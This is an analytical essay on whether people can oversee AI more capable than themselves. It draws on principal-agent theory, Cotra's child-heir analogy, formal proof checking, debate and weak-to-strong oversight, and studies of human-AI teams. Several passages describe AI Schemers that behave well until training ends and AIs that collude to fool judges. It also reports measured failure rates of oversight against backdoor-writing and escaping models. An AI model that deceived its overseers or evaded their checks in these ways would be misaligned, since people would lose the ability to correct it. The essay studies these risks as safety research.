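People often direct experts who know more than they do. Shareholders own companies whose products they couldn't make, and a health minister with no medical training can decide how a country runs its hospitals. These arrangements last, so knowing less than the experts doesn't make control impossible.

Aghion and Tirole use similar cases as evidence that formal authority may give little real control. Shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. A country's president really controls only a few of the executive branch's decisions. Shareholders are therefore weak evidence that the less informed can stay in control, because they control rather little from day to day.

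Still, most managers do not take the company for themselves. Owners can influence what managers want by choosing whom to recruit, how to train them and what kind of career to offer. They can write rules that limit what managers may do, and they keep some decisions for themselves. Shareholders elect directors and vote on mergers, and headquarters tends to keep decisions that affect the whole firm while leaving purchasing and manufacturing to the divisions. Aghion and Tirole's model implies that a boss should keep the decisions she knows well from experience.

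An owner can also wait to intervene until after managers have acted. Shareholders can replace a management team through a takeover or a contested vote, and legislators can remove a president by impeachment. Intervening takes a lot of money or effort, so it makes sense only when a large loss is at stake. Owners can keep some control this way without following every decision, as long as somebody notices the large losses and the manager can't prevent the intervention.

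Those two conditions usually hold because the people around the manager are about as capable as he is. A rival bidder employs people who can read the accounts. A minister who doubts one official's advice can ask another official, a university or a foreign government. A dismissed chief executive can't stay in office by being clever, because the bank and the staff will stop following his instructions. An individual shareholder may be ignorant, but relies on auditors, lawyers, judges and competitors who are well informed. A superior AI could anticipate these checks better than any human could carry them out.

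A supervisor may also be unable to change an agent's motives. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to companies that buy AI advice from an outside vendor. An ordinary employer can rewrite incentives and monitoring, but a company that uses a commercial model can't change the values the vendor trained into it. Park tested models on 20 business decisions with two options each. Llama was much less able to change its recommendation for a legitimate reason after Meta's alignment training than before it. Leading commercial models were about as rigid or more so.

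This shows that a manager who signs off on AI advice can be carrying out somebody else's priorities, though the AI may still be under human control, because the vendor can retrain it. In the shareholder comparison, Park's companies resemble investors who can sell their shares but can't replace the board. The vendor has more power over the model, but it has the harder task of finding out whether its training has produced the motives it wanted.

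Software is another everyday counterexample. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* sets out the case that people will lose control of the future because AI will make better decisions and so end up making most of them. The main counterargument it lists is that people don't generally become disempowered by owning software that is far superior to them, even when it makes many decisions for them. For example, people still decide where to go on holiday when they use a navigation program that has data on every road in the country.

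Navigation programs are a good counterexample to the claim that ability alone transfers power. But their task is narrow, and users find out on arrival whether they worked. AI Impacts' argument also covers AI systems that manipulate the situation to make decisions nobody assigned to them, which navigation programs can't do. The counterexample therefore applies only to AI that people hand decisions to and whose results they can judge.

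### The child who has to hire a manager

Ajeya Cotra's 2021 guest post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes describes a very different owner, an eight-year-old who inherits a $1 trillion company. The child has to hire an adult to run it, invest the money and make the decisions a parent would, but has no trusted adult to ask and can't see résumés or check references. The applicants include Saints, who want to help; Sycophants, who do whatever pleases the child in the short term or fits the letter of the instructions; and Schemers, who want the company for their own purposes.

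The child could ask applicants to explain their strategies, but wouldn't know which strategy was best. Choosing the applicant whose decisions are most like the child's own would be no better, since a company run on an eight-year-old's judgement would probably fail, and a Schemer could imitate the child until the contract was signed. The child could instead let several applicants run the company for a while and keep whoever got the best results. But a Sycophant would do well on results that a child can see, and a Schemer would behave perfectly until the trial was over.

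The child stands for people training an AI more capable than themselves, and the job trial stands for the training. Cotra argues that training mostly rewards behaviour that people can observe and approve of, and all three kinds of applicant can behave that way. The child has full formal authority when hiring, but a bad choice may leave the child penniless by the time he or she is old enough to understand why.

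Cotra calls the analogy imperfect and offers it only to convey some intuitions. Unlike a child choosing among applicants, a developer can make a thousand copies of an AI and put each through a different test. This helps against a Sycophant whose tricks show up in some of the tests, but less against a Schemer that can tell when it is being tested.

The analogy also deliberately leaves out the protections real heirs have. A wealthy orphan would normally have a guardian, and a court could remove a guardian who stole. When Cotra retold the story in 2023 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, references were available but couldn't reliably show who had the child's long-term interests at heart, and the child still had no adult allies. With one competent and loyal adult, the child would be in roughly the shareholder's position, unable to run the company but able to find out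 who was cheating.

Both analogies therefore depend on whether people overseeing a superior AI can find such an ally. Other humans can't fill the role, because in the analogy they are children too. The optimists Cotra describes think AIs could fill it if people rewarded them for reporting one another, since even a Sycophant would then have a reason to expose a Schemer. The pessimists expect most models to be Schemers that don't care about human approval. They think that once such models were collectively more powerful than people, they would gain more by cooperating than by informing on each other.

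The optimists don't need every AI to be loyal. A company can catch a dishonest manager with an auditor who cares only about the fee. But the auditor has to value the fee more than anything the manager could offer, and the company has to be able to pay it and punish a false report. People would need to establish the same conditions for AI auditors while they could still test whether those auditors were telling the truth. The heir grows up, so a manager who behaved for ten years would then face a competent owner, whereas people supervising ever more capable AI would be best able to test it at the start.

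## Is checking an AI's work easier than doing it?

People who know less than an AI could still catch its mistakes if recognising a mistake takes less knowledge than avoiding one. This is true of some work, such as factoring. A person looking for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 can divide it by each prime number in turn, starting from 2, and will succeed on the twenty-third try, with 83. Someone who already has the answer, 83 × 97, can confirm it with one multiplication without knowing how it was found.

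Checking is easier here because the problem comes with a test that any answer must pass, and applying the test takes much less work than searching for an answer. Nobody has proved whether every problem with a quick test can also be solved quickly. This is known as the P versus NP question, and most computer scientists expect the answer to be no.

A quick test doesn't give people a comparative advantage in checking, though. If an AI also needs 23 divisions to find the factors and one multiplication to confirm them, its ratio of checking to producing is the same as the person's, so neither has the lower opportunity cost, however fast the AI is. For keeping control of an AI, opportunity cost matters less than the fact that a weaker party can apply the test correctly. Someone who multiplies 83 by 97 and gets 8,051 knows the answer is right, even if it came from an AI that is far more capable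 or is trying to deceive them.

### Long arguments and business strategies

A long argument has no such test. If one of its 1,000 steps is wrong, the conclusion may be wrong too, and a reader has to check every step to find out. A reader who mistakenly doubts 1% of the sound steps will raise about ten false alarms and at most one real one. To tell them apart, the reader needs roughly the understanding needed to write those parts of the argument.

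Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* describes a researcher who asked ChatGPT and Claude for ideas in high-energy physics, then left them to choose a topic and draft a paper together. The models finished the draft within hours, and people then spent weeks checking it and its calculations.

A business strategy is even harder to check, because the only real test is to carry it out. Even then, the result may be due to a recession or a rival's mistake rather than the quality of the strategy, and the company never sees how the alternative would have gone. To judge a strategy in advance, a board has to forecast what customers and competitors will do, which is most of the work of devising one.

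Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the same difficulty in software. A senior engineer can check an AI's factual claims against the documentation, but there is no such reference for its advice on whether to favour speed or readability, which comes from patterns it absorbed in training. They propose that the AI's reasoning be recorded in a structured form, with claims, evidence and limits, which experts would inspect and endorse for later users. One careful check could then serve many decisions. But the check would miss any reasoning the record leaves out, and Liu and colleagues point out that a model's explanation often doesn't reflect how it reached its answer.

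Experts sometimes have to do the work themselves before they can check an AI's version of it. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, wanted to test AI on research problems whose answers had never appeared online. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that Raju asked other physicists for problems that take top physicists about a day. Contributors had to give up a possible publication or carry out a small research project just for the test.

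Having the answer in advance doesn't make an expert a reliable checker either. Sky News Arabia also reports that an OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 problems in a test that included unpublished physics. In some cases its answers differed from the experts' solutions, and when the researchers rechecked their own steps, they found subtle calculation errors. An examiner who relied only on the experts' solutions would have marked those correct answers wrong. However, the experts did find their mistakes once they knew which solutions to recheck.

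### What a machine-checked proof leaves for people

Mathematicians can now write some long arguments in a form that a computer can check quickly. They use Lean, a programming language in which definitions, theorems and proofs are all code. A program called the kernel checks each proof against the statement it is meant to prove. If the proof passes, the statement is proved and nobody needs to read the proof, as *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) explains.

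The proofs can be far too long to read. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a lecture on mathematics and AI, Claude took eleven days to complete a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem of about fourteen million lines. Reading it at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take a person about 16 months.

Lean also lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, so someone has to check that no such gaps or extra assumptions remain, which a computer can do too. It is harder to make sure that the formal statement matches what people meant. Suppose a company wants proof that a program sorts lists, and the formal statement requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. The proof would be valid, but the statement should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

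A valid formal proof also doesn't show that the written explanation beside it is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, along with a false proof of it. The false proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 when x is 0, whereas the original expression is 1. They asked the chatbot to write this argument in Lean. It returned a correct proof that used the right factors, and Lean accepted it, so anyone who took this as a check on the original argument would have been misled.

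They found the same problem in a much more important proof. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 8, 2026) presents a solution to the roughly 90-year-old question of whether smooth fluid motion can break down. OpenAI released a written proof and a Lean version. In one lemma, the written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere the two use substantially different arguments. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, but say the written proof still needs ordinary peer review. OpenAI responded that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

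This is mostly a nuisance in mathematics, since the theorem is true either way. It is more worrying for oversight in general, because a person overseeing an AI usually reads its explanation, which may not describe what the AI did even when the result passes every test.

An AI can compare the two versions too. When Bastounis and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, that they were concerned about the lemma, it found the mismatch between four and five derivatives in under four minutes. The researchers also prove that translating ordinary language faithfully into Lean is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. But that result concerns the worst cases, and it is no reason to think people would do better with them.

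### The Yang–Mills review

The clearest recent case of people checking mathematics they could not have produced began on October 26, 2026, when OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory. This means that the equations physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces are mathematically well defined. Existence is the first part of a Millennium Prize problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. The announcement, quoted in the blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, dates the written proof to September 9 and the completed Lean version to October 16, so putting the proof into a form a computer could check took more than five weeks.

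Five outside physicists reviewed the proof and accepted it on November 10. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the Lean code runs to around a million lines and the written proof to 1,147 pages, which the committee said it does "not claim to fully understand". The physicists concentrated instead on checking that the definitions and problem statements match the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and that the formal version fits the informal one (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*).

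This turned out to be necessary. In a later statement, Douglas and colleagues say that a computer can determine whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard part is checking whether it proves the theorem that was announced. The theorem that OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to show that the constructed theory is Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. It also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work it builds on.

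People can disagree about the meaning of a theorem even when they all accept the proof. Peter Woit of Columbia University objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI established only a weak form of existence. The official description of the prize problem, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, excludes that form unless other techniques establish further properties of the theory. Jaffe was one of the five reviewers. Lean can't resolve this dispute because the disagreement is about what the problem requires.

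The review is good evidence that people can usefully check work beyond their own ability. The committee's task did not grow with the length of the proof, because a theorem with a million-line proof can have a short statement. But it took five leading specialists to notice that the first statement was too weak, and less expert reviewers might have accepted it. The approach also needs a goal that somebody can state formally, and nobody knows how to state as a theorem that a business strategy is wise or that an AI's plan for a power grid will do no serious harm.

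Mathematicians also want more from a proof than certainty that the result is true. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on December 4, calls the formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, announced two weeks earlier, a moment of enormous historic significance. It adds that people have yet to understand the proof, and that the institute's prize rules concern both correctness and the acceptance that comes from understanding. Thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard in October reached a similar position. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice, and that subject experts guide the libraries of definitions and results that such proofs use.

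A conference could encourage authors to understand their papers by asking for a video in which an author explains each one. The video would test the author's understanding more than the theorem's correctness, since someone can speak fluently about a false result, but it would make it more likely that at least one person could answer questions about the paper.

### Helping a weaker judge

For work that no machine can check, researchers have looked for other ways to let a weaker judge oversee a stronger AI, which they call scalable oversight. In debate, one of the best-known methods, two AIs argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either decides who is right. A judge who could never find the error in a 1,000-step argument may be able to settle a dispute about step 412 once a debater points to it. This works only if a debater both finds the error and points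 it out, and if the judge can understand step 412.

In assisted judging, the judge works with an AI helper instead of listening to two opponents. The helper might list possible flaws in an answer, find the relevant passage in a long document, or write tests for a program. The judge has less to search through but must decide how much to trust the helper, which could leave out the most serious flaw.

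Weak-to-strong training, by contrast, doesn't require the judge's verdicts to be very good. A weak model, standing in for people, labels examples as right or wrong, and researchers train a stronger model on those labels. They hope the stronger model will learn the rule behind the labels instead of copying their mistakes. Suppose 80% of the labels are correct. A model that imitates the labeller perfectly will be right 80% of the time, while a model that learns the real rule could be right every time. But a model that is always right will agree with only 80% of the labels, so a supervisor who has only the labels to go by would prefer the imitator, which agrees with all of them.

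None of these methods relies on comparative advantage. Debate and assisted judging make the overseer better at judging in absolute terms, by having AIs do the parts the overseer can't. Weak-to-strong training tries to get good results from an overseer who stays bad at judging. Researchers want a weaker judge because they can't yet trust the stronger AI to judge itself, and that would be true even if the AI had no other work to do.

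So these methods might keep people in control of a superior AI even if the argument from comparative advantage fails. However, as AI does more of the checking, people do less of it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a helper can raise a boss's chance of knowing which project is best, but only to the extent that the helper is honest. Liu and colleagues also worry that when one AI evaluates another, there may be no outside standard of truth.

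### How success falls as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much stronger an AI can be than its overseer before oversight fails. They had language models of different abilities play four games in which one side was the overseer and the other tried to defeat the oversight.

Their measure of the capability gap is Elo, the rating system used in chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is

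1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A player with a 400-point lead should win about 91% of the time. Each model has one rating as overseer, another as opponent, and a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. The table gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the opponent's general rating is 400 points higher than the overseer's.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
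|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As a group of five villagers, identify the one secret killer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing two AIs argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

At this gap, the debate judge learns almost nothing from the debate. Debate's success rate is much higher than those of the other games, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, while a random player would almost never win the other games. The success rates in those games fall further as the gap widens.

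Greater ability had different effects in the four games. In Debate and Wargames, stronger models were better overseers but hardly better opponents. In Mafia, skill at detecting the killer rose faster than skill at hiding. Backdoor Code was the worrying case, since attackers gained more from greater ability than auditors did. Stronger attackers did better because they more often produced a backdoor that worked, not because their working backdoors were harder to spot.

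The estimates in the table already allow for supervision in stages, which Engels and colleagues call nested scalable oversight. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Suppose an overseer beats an equally capable opponent 91% of the time in some game, and general ability translates fully into skill on both sides. By their formula, direct supervision of an AI that is 800 points ahead works only 9% of the time. With four stages of 200 points each, the overseer wins 76% of the time at each stage, but all four have to succeed, so the overall chance is 33%. With eight stages, the chance at each rises to 85%, but the overall chance falls to 27%.

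People may also have to repeat the process for every new generation of AI. If each attempt had a 5% chance of failing and failure were permanent, the chance of still being in control would drop below half after 14 attempts.

These figures come from curves that Engels and colleagues fitted to results from simple games, so they are poor guides to the odds of controlling a superior AI. The researchers told the models to be deceptive instead of training them to be, and the backdoors were often obvious to humans. In the debates, the AIs argued against each other. Advanced AIs might instead cooperate to fool the judge, and Cotra describes pessimists who expect them to.

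The overseers in these games were also AIs. A better model can replace an AI overseer, but people's unaided ability stays roughly the same. In a nested scheme, people directly oversee only the first and weakest AI, and all later oversight depends on AIs that passed an earlier check. People could still have formal authority to stop the process at any stage, but they would depend on those AIs to tell them when to stop it.

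### Does catching an error take the skill to do the work?

The main objection to relying on human checkers is that a plausible error looks right to anyone who lacks the skill to do the work. Osano (2026) makes this argument about university mathematics students in *Ascertaining Learning*. Some checks take little effort and are limited in scope, but others require nearly as much skill as producing the work. Osano describes a pessimistic view in which students can't critique a proof they couldn't have constructed, or spot an error in a derivation if they never learned the correct version.

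Osano gives two reasons why calculators took over arithmetic without making people unable to judge the results: students learned the basics first, and calculators couldn't formulate a problem or construct a proof, so people still had to learn to do those things. But generative AI produces plausible output at every level of the subject. It can also be confidently wrong in ways a beginner can't detect, and a step-by-step explanation makes such an error more persuasive. Osano therefore recommends that students learn to construct work before they delegate it, and delegate only as much as they can independently verify.

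People can check some work they couldn't do, so the objection is too strong if it means that nobody ever can. The Yang–Mills committee accepted a proof that its members don't claim to fully understand. A person who could never find the factors of a large number can still check them by multiplying, and a diner who can't cook can tell that a meal is too salty. Such checks are possible when the work has a consequence people can observe, such as a number, a taste or a result from Lean's kernel.

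The objection is much stronger where the only evidence is the quality of the reasoning, as is the case for many of the decisions that matter for control. Deciding whether to trust an AI's plan for training its successor is more like judging a business strategy than multiplying two numbers. Osano's advice also becomes harder to follow as AI improves. Students can practise constructing proofs because their teachers already know how, but nobody can teach an overseer to do work that only a superior AI has ever done. If people delegated only what they could verify, they would leave much of that AI's ability unused.

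## Does adding a person to a better AI improve its decisions?

A person who can't verify an AI's work can still give a second opinion on it. Whether that opinion should ever change the decision depends on how often the person and the AI are each right and whether they tend to be wrong about the same things.

### How much a weaker judgment should count

Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely beforehand, and several judges make their mistakes independently of one another. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) sets out the best way to combine their votes, which Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982. A judge who is right with probability p gets a weight of

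log(p / (1 − p)).

The fraction is the judge's odds of being right. Someone who tosses a coin has odds of 1, so their weight is zero. With natural logarithms, an AI that is right 99% of the time has a weight of about 4.60, and a person who is right 70% of the time has a weight of 0.85. Five people who all disagree with the AI have a combined weight of 4.24, so the AI's answer should stand. Six people have a combined weight of 5.08 and should overrule the AI, but they will be right only about 62% of the time when they do.

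All six people will disagree with the AI on roughly one question in 530. Following them on those questions raises accuracy from 99% to about 99.05%, or one more right answer in every 2,200 questions. The six people have to make 13,200 judgments to get that one extra right answer.

People can add much more if the AI can flag the questions it is unsure about. Suppose it is unsure about 2% of the questions and gets only 60% of those right. Its weight on them is 0.41, so a single person who is right 70% of the time on the same questions should overrule it. Giving that person only the unsure questions raises overall accuracy to 99.2%. The person judges ten of every 500 questions, and this adds one right answer. A person's confidence is useful too, since someone who is mediocre overall may know a few cases very well.

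A weaker judge can help a stronger one if the two make different errors and their confidence indicates which to trust. This is much harder with a superior AI. If the AI is more accurate on every kind of case that anyone can identify in advance, its judgment should always count for more than one person's, and only a group could be right to overrule it.

In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that both conditions held in a test of neuroscience knowledge. Human experts and three of Meta's Llama 2 models saw two versions of a study's abstract, one with altered results, and picked the one they thought was real. The models were slightly more accurate than the experts. Even so, a formula that combined answers, weighting each by confidence, did better whenever it included a human, and a model gained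 more from a human partner than from a second model. Without the confidence ratings, teams with a human no longer reliably beat teams of models. The researchers deliberately kept the gap in ability small, because a team can't improve on a member who is never wrong.

### When a person makes the final decision

In that study a formula combined the answers. More often an AI gives advice and a person decides, so the person has to judge how much weight to give the advice. This was the arrangement in over 95% of the systems analysed in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

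To compare such different experiments, they used a measure called Hedges' g:

g ≈ (average score of the team − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation of the scores,

with a correction for small samples. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means that the team scored 2.3 points lower.

On average, teams of a person and an AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The second comparison is slightly unfair to teams, because choosing the better performer after seeing the results also rewards luck. This matters mainly when the person and the AI are about equally good.

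Teams did far worse where the AI was the stronger party. In those experiments g was −0.54, whereas teams in which the human was stronger beat both members, with a g of 0.46. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with two tasks from one set of experiments, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on both:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
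| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

One hypothesis is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over an AI. People who could barely tell a fake hotel review from a real one overruled the AI in the wrong places. Someone overseeing an AI that outperforms them would be in the same position.

The type of task also mattered. Combining people with AI lowered performance on choices between fixed options (g = −0.27), a category that includes approving or rejecting an AI's proposal. It may have raised performance when the task was to create something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19, not significantly different from zero).

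Most of the AI in those experiments was older than today's chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone therefore built AI agents to find, read and pool new experiments on generative AI (*AutoAnalysis*, 2026). By October 26, 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Teams of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). But in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone (171 comparisons), teams did worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35). Without eight unusual experiments, the loss shrinks to −0.20.

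The gain over people working alone was larger where the AI was stronger, as in 2024. This is a weak argument for keeping the person, since people can improve on their own performance just by always following a more accurate AI. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* makes this point, which raises the question of why anyone should involve them, apart from legal and ethical reasons. Dividing a task into parts seems more promising. Teams that did so did better by both measures, but the experiments also differed in other ways, and results varied so widely that the averages predict little about any particular use.

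*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) argues that the 2024 results are too pessimistic because participants had little chance to learn. In the typical study, they had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and never found out which answers were right. Teams tended to beat their better member when participants saw the AI's explanations and also learned the right answers (g = 0.30), but tended to do worse than that member when participants saw explanations without the right answers (g = −0.31). However, the positive figure rests on only 24 comparisons and could be due to chance, and no study deliberately varied the feedback.

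The objection is reasonable, but it supports human oversight less than it supports teamwork in general. In three studies with detailed records, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to side with a better-performing AI if they received informative feedback. People who learn this stop making the team's decisions worse, but they also stop influencing them. Feedback also requires someone to know the right answers, which is difficult when only a superior AI can work them out.

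### Giving people the cases the AI is unsure about

Another approach is to use a rule to assign each case to a person or the AI. Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave people the sentences on which the AI was least confident. The AI tried to check each sentence 50 times, and the researchers measured its confidence by how many valid attempts agreed.

They then tried nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Average accuracy clearly rose only when people saw the search results and quotations the AI had found, without its reasoning or verdict. This raised people's accuracy from 71% to 79% on sentences the AI had judged correctly, and did not lower it on sentences the AI had got wrong. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when it was right, but accepted more of its mistakes. When several people saw only the evidence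 and voted on each sentence, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% when people had no help.

That benefit didn't last. After more practice, people checking sentences without help were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%, and the AI's evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences. Showing them its full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate. The AI stayed the same throughout, so the best way to combine people and the AI changed only because the people had improved, and it would change again as AI improved.

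*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same lead researcher, Rishub Jain, tested the approach on a wider range of tasks. More than 420 people and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered questions about science, long documents, factual claims and deception. The AI was right 68.9% of the time, and the human raters' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. Choosing between the two by confidence gave 69.3%, which is 0.4 percentage points more than the AI alone, or about four questions out of 952. The study was far too small to show that such a gain was real.

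The AI was wrong and people were right on 8.9% of the questions. A perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached 77.8% accuracy, but the actual rule achieved less than a twentieth of the possible gain. The AI was often about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. The questions it was least confident about were also poor ones to hand to people, who found them hard too. On a subset of these questions, the AI was right 37.7% of the time and unaided people 28.4%. In the fact-checking study, by contrast, people did better than the AI on the sentences it found difficult.

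The questions about deception are the most relevant to controlling AI. On these, the AI's confidence predicted whether its answer was right no better than chance. People beat the AI on only one of the three sets of deception questions, by one question out of 60. But people and the AI noticed different things. In one set of cases, people saw signs that resembled everyday fraud, while the AI found sabotage hidden in routine operations.

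That difference would be valuable if someone found a way to use it. Xu and colleagues tried having the AI break each case into smaller questions and give people the ones it was unsure about. For one conversation, it produced questions about gardening advice but none about whether the other AI was behaving suspiciously.

The people in this study were members of the public, and experts might have done better on the science questions. But GPT-5-mini was far from the strongest AI available, and a stronger one would make fewer mistakes for people to correct.

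### Doctors using AI

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so most of its advantage disappeared when physicians used it.

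Some newer studies report larger improvements. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 doctors diagnosed 40 cases, then tried again after seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-level doctors and from 59% to 83% among senior ones, though seeing the cases a second time may account for part of the gain. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 65% of consultations without AI and 75% with it. In a radiology experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, accuracy was only five points higher with a model's standard advice, and the difference was not statistically significant.

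Such gains show how much AI helps doctors. To find out whether doctors help the AI, researchers have to compare doctors using the AI with the AI alone. The 2024 trial did this, and adding doctors made the result worse.

Working with AI might also make people less skilled. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. After AI assistance became routine, the share of unassisted procedures in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Critics point out that the patients before and after differed and that the study covered only 19 doctors. If the effect is real, people's judgments should count for less relative to the AI's. In the example at the start of this section, a fall in people's accuracy from 70% to 65% would raise the number of people needed to overrule the AI from six to eight.

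### Do AIs make the same mistakes as one another?

A company that wants a second opinion on an AI's decision could ask another AI or a person. The best reason to ask a person is that two AIs may miss the same problems, in which case their agreement is only weak evidence that the decision is right.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random among the three wrong options. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found 87% agreement among models that were wrong about the same legal question. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%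 and the best single model scored 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they always coincide. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a group is worth as

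n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ their average error correlation. Six leading models with a correlation of 0.44 are worth about 1.9 independent judges.

Adding five weaker models, whose errors had little in common with those of the leading models, doubled this to about 3.8. But a simple majority of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%. The weaker models contributed new information, but the vote gave them too much weight. Adding people to a group of AIs could go wrong in the same way.

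Voting among models cannot help when every model is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that every one of 67 models failed on the same 5.2% of a set of maths problems, more than twice the share that correlations between pairs of models would predict. The figure is uncertain because it comes from only 17 problems. Still, no method of choosing among the models' answers could have solved any of them. A person might have, though problems that every model gets wrong may also be too hard for most people.

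Some of the overlap may come from mistakes in the tests. Margondai and colleagues cite an estimate that the answer key has errors for 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, the test Kim and colleagues used. When good models agree on the right answer to such a question, they will all be marked wrong. This would make accurate models in particular appear to share errors, since they make few real ones.

Even if AIs share many errors, a person isn't necessarily a better second judge than another AI. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 10,000 yes-or-no decisions, and a second judge reviews all 10,000 cases without seeing the first AI's answers.

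| Second judge | Errors disputed, out of 100 | Correct decisions disputed, out of 9,900 | Share of objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that is right 99% of the time, with independent errors | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| AI that is right 99% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.56 | 44 | 44 | 50% |
| Person who is right 70% of the time, with independent errors | 70 | 2,970 | 2% |

The person disputes more of the AI's errors than a second AI with the same blind spots as the first would, but 98% of the person's objections are wrong. The person is still valuable if a quick test can settle each dispute, because 3,040 tests will uncover 70 errors. If the only evidence is the track records of the person and the AI, the best policy is to always side with the AI.

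Many people together would do better if their errors were independent, but people, like AI models, share errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Even so, by Hossain and colleagues' formula, a crowd of any size with a correlation of 0.2 is equivalent to at most five independent judges, fewer than the six needed to overrule the AI in the opening example. The formula is only a rough guide here because it describes how much a group's average varies, not how often its majority is right.

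### Chess and forecasting

For some years after chess programs overtook people, a person could still improve a program's results. In 2005 two amateurs using ordinary computers won an online tournament that allowed any combination of people and programs, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were good at choosing which positions the programs should search more deeply. But by 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that a person paired with a chess program could hardly do better than defer to it.

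By contrast, they expected AI to gain no meaningful lead over trained people in forecasting. They argued that chance plays so large a part in events like elections that good human forecasters already predict them almost as well as possible.

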